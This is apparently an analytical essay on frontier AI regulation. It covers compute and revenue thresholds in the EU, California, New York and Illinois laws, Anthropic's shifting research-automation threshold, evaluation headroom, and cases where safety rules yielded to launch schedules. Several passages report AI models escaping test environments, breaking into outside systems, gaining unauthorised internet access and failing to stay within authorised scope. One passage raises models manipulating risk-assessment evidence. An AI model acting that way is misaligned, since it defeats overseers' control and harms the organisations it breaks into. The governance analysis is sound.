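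California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. According to the statute text published by the California Department of Technology, a developer is covered as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a large developer as $1 million per violation.

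New York and Illinois adopted the same 10^26 figure, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that Illinois also copied the $500 million test and that its law takes effect in January 2027, with many of the duties starting a year later.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
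|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
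| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for yearly outside audits |

None of these American laws limits how dangerous a model may be. California decided in advance which companies must write a capability threshold, but let those companies choose what it is.

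The procedures for changing the thresholds differ. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. Legislators removed that power and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). The state's previous bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given officials more discretion. The text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB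 1047)* let a state agency set new compute thresholds by regulation from 2027 and kept the original ones in force until it did so. In New York and Illinois, the legislature can amend the figure like any other part of a statute.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Both criteria favour a threshold based on compute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape it for years.

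### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best measure available for deciding which models to examine more closely. Scaling laws connect training compute to a model's prediction error. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so their failures do more harm. Because each of these relationships is imprecise, Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

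Measures such as estimated risk or tested capability follow danger more closely than training compute does, but they aren't available when the training run begins. A developer can estimate compute before training and calculate it easily afterwards, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model. A developer who trims a run to stay below a compute threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. Because compute costs money, the threshold also keeps small companies out of scope without a separate exemption.

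One proposal would have the threshold trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment, and would base the choice of safeguards on the results. It also allows precautionary safeguards at the threshold itself, provided the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Safeguards would then be in place before the evidence is available, and the developer would have a reason to produce that evidence quickly.

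Koessler also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds, where Koessler and colleagues deny that a compute threshold can be a test of acceptable risk. Such a test has to refer to the likelihood and severity of harm, which training compute does not measure. Two models could each be trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP but pose different risks because only one developer had removed detailed virology data. The risk from either model could also rise after release, with no change in its training compute, because more criminals wanted to use it or a country's defences had weakened. The two papers are consistent, because compute is a sensible way to decide which models to examine even though it cannot show whether their risk is acceptable.

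### The arithmetic of a fixed number

For most language models, training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens.

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion (10^12) parameters therefore reaches the California threshold after

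10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion. It reaches the European one after 1.7 trillion. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If this model used a tenth of them, it would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The developer chooses both quantities before it starts, which is why it can know so early which laws will apply.

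The difficulty is how long the number stays useful. Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, gave the growth in training compute as about fourfold a year since 2010. Suppose that the largest runs now grow fivefold. A threshold set at twice the size of today's largest run will last for log 2 ÷ log 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. The result does not depend much on the exact rate:

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Time to pass a threshold at twice today's largest | Time to pass one at ten times today's largest |
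|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 25 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 20 months |
| 5 times | 5 months | 17 months |

Even the tenfold margin lasts only about as long as the Abilene data centre took to go from land clearing to its first working building. To keep its threshold ahead of the frontier when a new data centre opens, a legislature would have to leave a very wide margin or let someone change the figure more often than once a year.

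Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they cut it to a third each year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take a ninth of that, about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years. On that assumption, the gap between the Californian and European thresholds equals about two years of progress. The actual rate is quite uncertain. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed after two years would be an eighth of the original, with a range from about a third to a twenty-eighth. The estimate also covers general skill at predicting text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

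Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Falling costs, which bring more small developers into scope, are a reason to raise it, as is evidence that the covered models are fairly harmless. Over two years at the rates assumed above, a threshold meant to follow the largest runs would have to rise 25-fold, while one meant to stay at the same level of capability would have to fall ninefold, leaving them 225 times apart. One number cannot serve both purposes, however careful the forecasting, so legislators have to decide what the threshold is for.

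California requires its department to recommend updates that keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and may need another law. A capability that is dangerous in the largest model of 2026 will still be dangerous when a much cheaper model has it in 2028, except to the extent that society's defences have improved.

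The opposite worry, that a threshold will cover too many developers, dominates the argument in Washington. David Sacks, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, objected on 30 November to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 and said a threshold a hundred times lower would burden smaller developers and help the richest ones. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes an October post in which he predicted that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

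Sacks has a point about the compute threshold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a model trained with a hundredth of the largest model's compute is nearly three years behind, and the cluster of 50,000 chips in the earlier example would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over two days. But the framework on which Anthropic based its draft also required high revenue or high spending, so it would not cover a start-up that had neither, however large its models. His argument is stronger against a compute threshold used alone. Mondaq's article on the Illinois law reports that a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, a threshold ten times higher, and that analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

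### What the total leaves out

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used for pretraining. They report that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to that total, and added 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They also consider it impractical to remeasure a model each time someone adjusts it. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the upper end, a model pretrained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, could perform like one pretrained with 10^26 FLOP.

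Their figures predate OpenAI's practice of asking staff to write a separate safety case for reinforcement learning. California's decision to count reinforcement learning now looks like the better choice, and a recital in the EU's Act also calls for counting post-training and synthetic data generation. But as with the FRONTIER Act, improvements that take little compute still barely raise the total.

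The totals also exclude the compute spent when people use the model. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of writing a working attack on a given piece of software each time it tries, and its user can check whether an attack works. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one working attack. A user with a large computing budget therefore has a much more dangerous tool than a user without one, although both have the same model.

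In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Take a large model with a trillion parameters that writes a trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and a small one with 100 billion parameters that learns from them:

- generating the text: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP
- training the small model: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

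Training the small model on text from the large one takes about a quarter of the compute set by the European threshold, even counting the compute used to generate that text. The small model will probably not learn everything the large one knows, but it may learn enough about one dangerous subject. Regulators could also count the compute used to train the large model, but then anyone who trained a small model on text from a commercial chatbot might count as a frontier developer.

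The count also applies to each model separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and their abilities increasingly depend on that software and on the computing power used to run them. A developer could combine three models of 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, none of which meets California's definition.

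One response is to count the compute used for an activity instead of for a training run. In November Newsom's administration published recommendations that would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and would allow the state to limit the use of AI to design AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan, describes this in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* as a cap on the computing power that a company can devote to having AIs do AI research. The total would include the compute that thousands of models use while working together, which a limit on training runs misses. The developer runs this work on chips it controls, so it can keep records. Deciding which work counts is harder, because the same AI agent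 may repair a data pipeline and later help train a successor, and a company close to its cap would be tempted to classify most of this as maintenance. The recommendations are not binding, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes, and the legislature would have to approve them. Disclosure alone would be a useful first step, since nobody can choose a sensible cap without knowing how much compute companies use for this work now.

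### Anthropic's research-automation threshold

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, regardless of how the developer built it. It therefore avoids most of the problems with compute thresholds, including those caused by efficiency gains and distillation. But someone has to measure the capability. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to define precisely, and the company has recorded its changes to the threshold.

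Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024 for systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for models that could fully automate the work of entry-level researchers and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The rewrite followed in February 2026. On 2 April Anthropic changed how it would judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, including some substantive changes "to make it better reflect our underlying intent". On 8 July it revised the threshold again and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

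Under the July wording, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. To count as a dramatic acceleration, the progress Anthropic observes or expects must be both twice as fast as it would otherwise have expected and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation, as opposed to more staff or chips, must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase.

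Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which compute and efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Suppose chips become scarce and the yearly gain would fall to threefold without AI's help, but AI brings it back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been otherwise, but the overall rate is unchanged, and the July revision makes clear that this does not count.

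Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady trend may just continue. That is a fair reading of one danger, but half of the progress at a company in this position would still come from AI systems. Anthropic warns in the policy that such systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. That danger depends on how much the company relies on its models, so it could be just as serious when progress is steady. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings could cover it, but that depends largely on how well the two definitions fit together.

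The comparison is also impossible to check directly, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. The company can survey its researchers or compare similar projects, but the result will still be an estimate. As staff use the models more, less unassisted work remains for comparison, so the threshold becomes harder to measure as it becomes more important.

Anthropic declared in November that it had reached the threshold, despite July's narrower wording, because the words "or expect" let it count future models. But anyone who had relied on the April wording in a contract or law would have had to ask which version applied.

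### Tests without enough headroom

Even a well-defined capability needs a test hard enough to measure it. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. In January 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, before a March correction that changed the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that level.

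Once a model completes nearly every task in a set, the estimate of its time horizon depends on the few it still fails, and one more success can change the estimate a great deal. If a policy had set a threshold at 40 hours, METR's tasks could not have distinguished a model at 20 hours from one at 80. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because people must do them first to establish how long they take, which for a month-long task means at least a month. If horizons double every four months, a new set with room for an eightfold increase lasts a year. OpenAI had a similar problem with ExploitBench.

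A test that has become too easy for a model still establishes the model's minimum capability. That is enough to require safeguards when the developer has to prove the model is safe, as Anthropic did under its policy until February, but not when someone else has to prove it is dangerous. Requiring safeguards on this basis makes false alarms more likely.

Another remedy is a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for testing with a sixfold buffer of effective compute, so that staff would have warning before a model reached a threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set the size of the buffer. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months, or about five months at the doubled rate. A margin that gives enough warning at the usual pace therefore gives only half as much when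 the pace doubles, which is the acceleration the research threshold is meant to detect.

Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards. This seems more promising than trying again to word the thresholds perfectly. For example, a developer could tighten internal monitoring when models do a stated share of its research tasks, without first settling whether progress has doubled. The developer would sometimes act too early, so the measures tied to an early threshold have to be light enough for a company to tolerate when they aren't yet needed.

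### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by making a law apply to large AI developers, regardless of their models' properties. The trigger could be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing power. American law already regulates many financial firms and insurers as institutions, partly because their products change too fast for rules about each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies that build frontier systems, so officials could know them individually.

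Ball and Ramakrishnan use SB 1047 to show what can go wrong when a law's requirements are triggered by features of a model. Critics expected the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations to cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper, and its sponsors later added a condition that training cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that letting an agency update such criteria would solve the problem. They also note that some risks are not tied to any particular model. A developer may lose secret training methods to a rival, or an employee may sabotage the systems that keep the developer's models under control. A law that regulates the company can require protection against both risks before there is a finished model to test.

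A spending trigger can also apply early, because a company commits money to chips and electricity long before it knows how many FLOP a particular model will take. If legislators counted signed contracts as well as past payments, the duties could begin when the developer adopts its development plan. A revenue test takes effect much later. If a developer trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in 2027, first sold it in 2028 and earned $2 billion that year, California would treat it as a large developer from January 2029. Until then, it would have to report incidents and publish basic information about the model, but would not need a safety framework.

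Size also has weaknesses as a measure of danger. A small group using stolen weights, or a distilled model that is good at one harmful task, spends far too little to meet a spending threshold. Companies can stay below the threshold by dividing spending among partners or describing research as product development, so a law needs rules on affiliates and accounting. Spending thresholds also go out of date, as other thresholds do. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures with inflation, which is simple but doesn't account for AI spending growing faster than inflation.

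Legislators could use several measures of size, as in the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative filed with the California Attorney General. Its measures include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, 500 AI employees and training above 10^26 FLOP. It also has a separate requirement about the capability of the developer's systems. A company would find it harder to stay below all of these measures than below one, but it would also find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied, because capability is difficult to measure.

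That problem returns anyway once officials have decided which companies to regulate. OpenAI's size as a developer does not show whether Astra needs more safeguards than its predecessor. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements might still concern the properties of models, within broader rules for the company. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi and colleagues.) Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is therefore a more convincing replacement for the compute threshold than for the capability threshold. It gives regulators a stable list of developers and leaves them to decide, with better information, what each new model requires.

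### Evidence that a threshold has worked

A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is tolerable. Even if the annual risk were 1 in 200, an intolerable level used in the earlier worked example, there would be a 95 per cent chance of no catastrophe in ten years, so regulators need evidence that accumulates faster.

Serious incidents involving models below a compute threshold are one source of evidence that it is too high. If models trained with 10^25 FLOP regularly behave dangerously, a threshold of 10^26 is too high, even if it separates the largest companies from the rest. But SB 53 requires incident reports only from developers above its threshold, so those reports cannot reveal this problem. The state would also have to collect reports from smaller developers, or ask researchers to run the same dangerous-capability tests on models well below the threshold.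 If tests showed that most covered models pose little risk, the threshold would be too low. Only a handful of models have exceeded 10^26 FLOP so far, so one surprising result could change the conclusion.

Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies but waiting may leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. On this view, a misplaced threshold can still be useful if it makes the right companies disclose enough for legislators to correct it. Its value then depends on whether legislators do so. California's first review is due by 1 January 2027, but the legislature could ignore it.

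If several developers reported training runs of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the line, regulators should suspect that they were avoiding the rule. For capability thresholds, the most important evidence is when the developer first forecast that it would cross the threshold, when its safeguards were ready, and when the model first had the capability. If a developer announces that a model has crossed a threshold only after staff have used it for months, the threshold has failed as a warning, even if the announcement is accurate.

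The best evidence would be a development plan that changed because of a threshold, with a smaller run, a later start or a security project that began a year earlier. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run may be an example, but outsiders cannot tell how much the research-automation threshold influenced that decision.

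## Whether requirements have held against schedules, spending and rivals

Safety requirements and development plans have conflicted at least a dozen times since 2024. Until the summer of 2026, the requirement usually changed, or the time allowed for meeting it did. From August 2026, developers more often moved their plans, though mostly by days or weeks.

It is much easier to see whether the safety requirement or the plan changed than to see why. A company that loosens a rule a week before a launch may have done it for the sake of the launch, or because the approaching launch made staff read the rule closely and find a mistake in it. The dates would be the same in both cases. Statements by the people involved are better evidence, and documents written at the time would be better still.

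| Date | Requirement as first stated | Plan it met | What gave way | Developer's stated reason | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI tests for catastrophic risk before release | Launch of GPT-4o | Testing time | It cut no corners | Staff accounts blame the launch date |
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests every three months, with a sixfold safety buffer | None named | Requirement | Frequent tests crowded out better ones, and the science could not support a precise buffer | Weak |
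| March 2025 | Anthropic defines the next level's evaluations before it has a model at the current level | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks away | Requirement | Unnecessary complexity | Timing only |
| April 2025 | OpenAI tests for catastrophic risk before release | Launch of o3 | Testing time | Automation made tests faster | Testers' accounts blame competition |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic protects model weights against most insiders | Claude Opus 4, eight days away | Requirement | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | Timing and a later remark by Karnofsky |
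| February 2026 | Anthropic does not train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Staying at the frontier | Requirement | Careless rivals would set the pace | Strong for rivals, weak for contracts |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI adds safeguards during development at "Critical" | Internal work on Astra | Part of the plan | It could not rule out "Critical" | Strong |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's new isolation and monitoring rules, written after an incident | Reinforcement learning | Plan, for two weeks or more | Safeguards had to catch up | Strong |
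| August 2026 | Anthropic's security standards for tests and training | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Plan, for several weeks | It was improving alignment and security | Fairly strong |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's containment rules from August | Training of its most capable models | Plan, for 11 days | A model had got past the controls | Strong |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's models stay within their authorised scope | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plan, with no new date | The model failed internal tests | Fairly strong, from press reports |
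| November 2026 | Anthropic's newly raised standards for pretraining | Its next frontier model | Plan, for at least six weeks | The standards came first | Moderate |

### Anthropic's changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic explains most of its revisions in the policy's change log, so its cases are the easiest to examine. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum interval between full tests and dropped the sixfold buffer. It also removed a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, on the grounds that those models had not reached a harmful threshold. For internal use and trusted customers, it replaced the requirement that safeguards withstand intensive attempts to break them with access controls and monitoring. The same update was stricter in other ways, as Anthropic began writing formal reports on capabilities and safeguards and brought internal critics and outside experts into its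 assessments.

None of the stated reasons refers to a release. The closest to schedule pressure is the complaint that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods. That is partly a budget question, and Anthropic does not say in the log whether it considered hiring more evaluators instead.

Anthropic had promised that by the time it developed a model at one safety level, it would have defined the evaluations for the next. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Under the old promise, the ASL-4 evaluations would have been due by then, which makes the timing of the change awkward.

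Anthropic removed a deadline shortly before it arrived, though it had already done part of the work the deadline was meant to prompt. The March update added a threshold above ASL-3 for weapons and separated out another for AI research, and the policy still required the company to check that a model entering ASL-3 did not need ASL-4. But Anthropic had put off describing what ASL-4 safeguards would be. Without internal records, outsiders cannot tell whether the launch prompted the change or whether the levels had stopped making sense.

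Anthropic made the change closest to a launch on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 and put the ASL-3 security standard into force. Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from the threats it had to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. The change excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

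It argued that a biological attack becomes much more likely when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them that access. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. For automated research, it saw the danger as a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an insider who stole the weights could publish them, giving many people an unguarded model. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic acted in that particular week, since it would have been just as good in October 2024, when the company last clarified which attackers the standard covered.

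Karnofsky's doubt that Anthropic could stop such insiders in the time available offers a partial explanation, based on the schedule. But he was giving his own view nine months later, and he did not say that the board narrowed the standard so that Opus 4 could launch.

The stricter wording would not necessarily have stopped the launch either. Under the policy then in force, if Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could. By changing the text, Anthropic avoided having to justify interim measures against insiders.

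### Shortened testing at OpenAI

In OpenAI's early cases, the company kept the requirement, and the issue was how much time it allowed for meeting it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, that staff had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into about a week. The company had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

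The Financial Times reported in April 2025, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had previously taken months. It said some people testing o3, a new reasoning model, had less than a week, and its sources blamed competition for the shorter testing times. OpenAI said that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

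These accounts are better evidence of cause than a pair of dates, because they come from people who worked on the tests. But most of them were anonymous, and people who are unhappy with a process are more likely to talk to a journalist than people who are content. OpenAI's reply also has some merit, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks by hand. But automation helps much less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

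### Contracts and the February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic gives competition as its reason for the February 2026 rewrite of its policy. It is less well known that the company was acting on a forecast, and gave up the promise before any rival had made it hard to keep. Anthropic admits in the policy that no careful developer had yet had to pause while careless ones carried on, but it considered this likely enough to prepare for.

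It is harder to say whether money also mattered. In November 2025, three months before the rewrite, Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026* (2025). By early December, Anthropic was reportedly negotiating a funding round that could value it at more than $300 billion and talking to banks about selling shares to the public. A company with such spending commitments and fundraising plans has an obvious reason to dislike a rule that might stop it training for years.

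But Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, nine months before the Microsoft announcement, so the contract cannot have started the process. It could still have affected how readily the board approved the rewrite.

At least one of the biggest contracts came afterwards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic finalised its agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. If either influenced the other, the policy may have influenced the contract, because a company can more easily commit to ten years of payments when no published promise could oblige it to stop training halfway through. This explanation is plausible, but the dates don't confirm it.

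### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

The requirement with the longest history was OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. The threshold was written in advance and did change what OpenAI was doing, but the controls that determined which work had to stop were new. John Strand, who owns a security firm, complained to the magazine that the AI companies had spent more than a year warning everyone else about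 the need for safeguards without adopting them.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote the rules behind its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Before July, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, and did not monitor every run that used tools. Immediately after the incident, it stopped frontier models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

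The pause was partial. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Altman explained the slowdown in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), writing that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A commitment that depends on what leaders feel can cover dangers nobody foresaw, which a written threshold can't, but it gives outsiders no way to show that the company should have stopped earlier. OpenAI also seems to have found its written rules too narrow, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was already rewriting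 the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's August rules did not prevent another escape. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. This went well beyond the procedure it had introduced in August, which told staff to pause the suspect activity. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

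OpenAI did pause training, but it judged for itself that resuming was safe. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so the public could not question the decision beforehand. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

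Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said that at the end of September OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Of OpenAI's decisions that year, this one probably had the most direct effect on customers, who would otherwise have had the model within weeks. Since the story came from press reports, it is unclear whether OpenAI had written down a pass mark before it saw the results. If it had, this would be the best example so far of a requirement stopping a release.

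Anthropic's pauses over the summer attracted less attention. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Halting evaluations removes the danger of the tests, but the developer learns less about what its models can do while the halt lasts.

By early December OpenAI had restarted the training it had stopped in August and September. Anthropic's next pretraining run, which it had postponed in November, was not due to start until January.

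### What a short pause costs

Rough arithmetic suggests that the idle hardware was the smallest part of the cost. A run like Astra's needs a cluster at least about the size of two Abilene buildings, which hold about $5.3 billion of computing hardware. Written off over four years, as in the earlier licensing example, that hardware loses $3.6 million in value a day. If OpenAI had left all of it idle, the loss would have been about $51 million for two weeks or $40 million for 11 days.

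The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI also does research on other clusters, or lower, because the chips were also used for plenty of other work. Either way, it is small for companies of this size. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or more than $180 million a day.

Rebuilding research systems, running the new monitors and arriving later than a competitor are all likely to cost more, though the cost of arriving later is hard to estimate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause, when most of the pause still remained, and OpenAI did not restart until October. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the release as a way to counter OpenAI's momentum, although Amodei had called for slower progress earlier that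 month. That account of Anthropic's motive is the reporter's interpretation.

### Compute contracts as a pressure on safety decisions

Anthropic's preparations to sell shares produced the most detailed public account so far of what an AI developer has promised to spend. In September 2026 Reuters saw a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it lists on a stock exchange. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries the Reuters story about the contracts, gives a total of at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. (The Reuters story in the Korea Times puts the same sum in the coming year, which doesn't fit the payment dates.)

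| Partner | Amount in the draft | Payment period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | – | Only after a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | None, since it must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar terms to Google's |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Until 2029 | Mostly cancellable at 90 days' notice |
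| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft fails to correct a material breach |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | – | – |

The commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $413.7 billion, or 80 per cent of the total. This matches the share that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

The public version, filed on 26 October, has larger figures. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion in cloud commitments, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The arrangement with xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic blacked out the combined total in one key passage. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that an estimate of $807 billion that circulated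 afterwards mixes firm obligations with spending that may never happen. The totals cannot be compared directly, but each is far more than Anthropic has ever earned.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than it has. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. Kahn reports that customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of work as of June. To generate the cash its own commitments require, Anthropic tells investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." If growth is slower than expected, the company could run short of cash and default on its financing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

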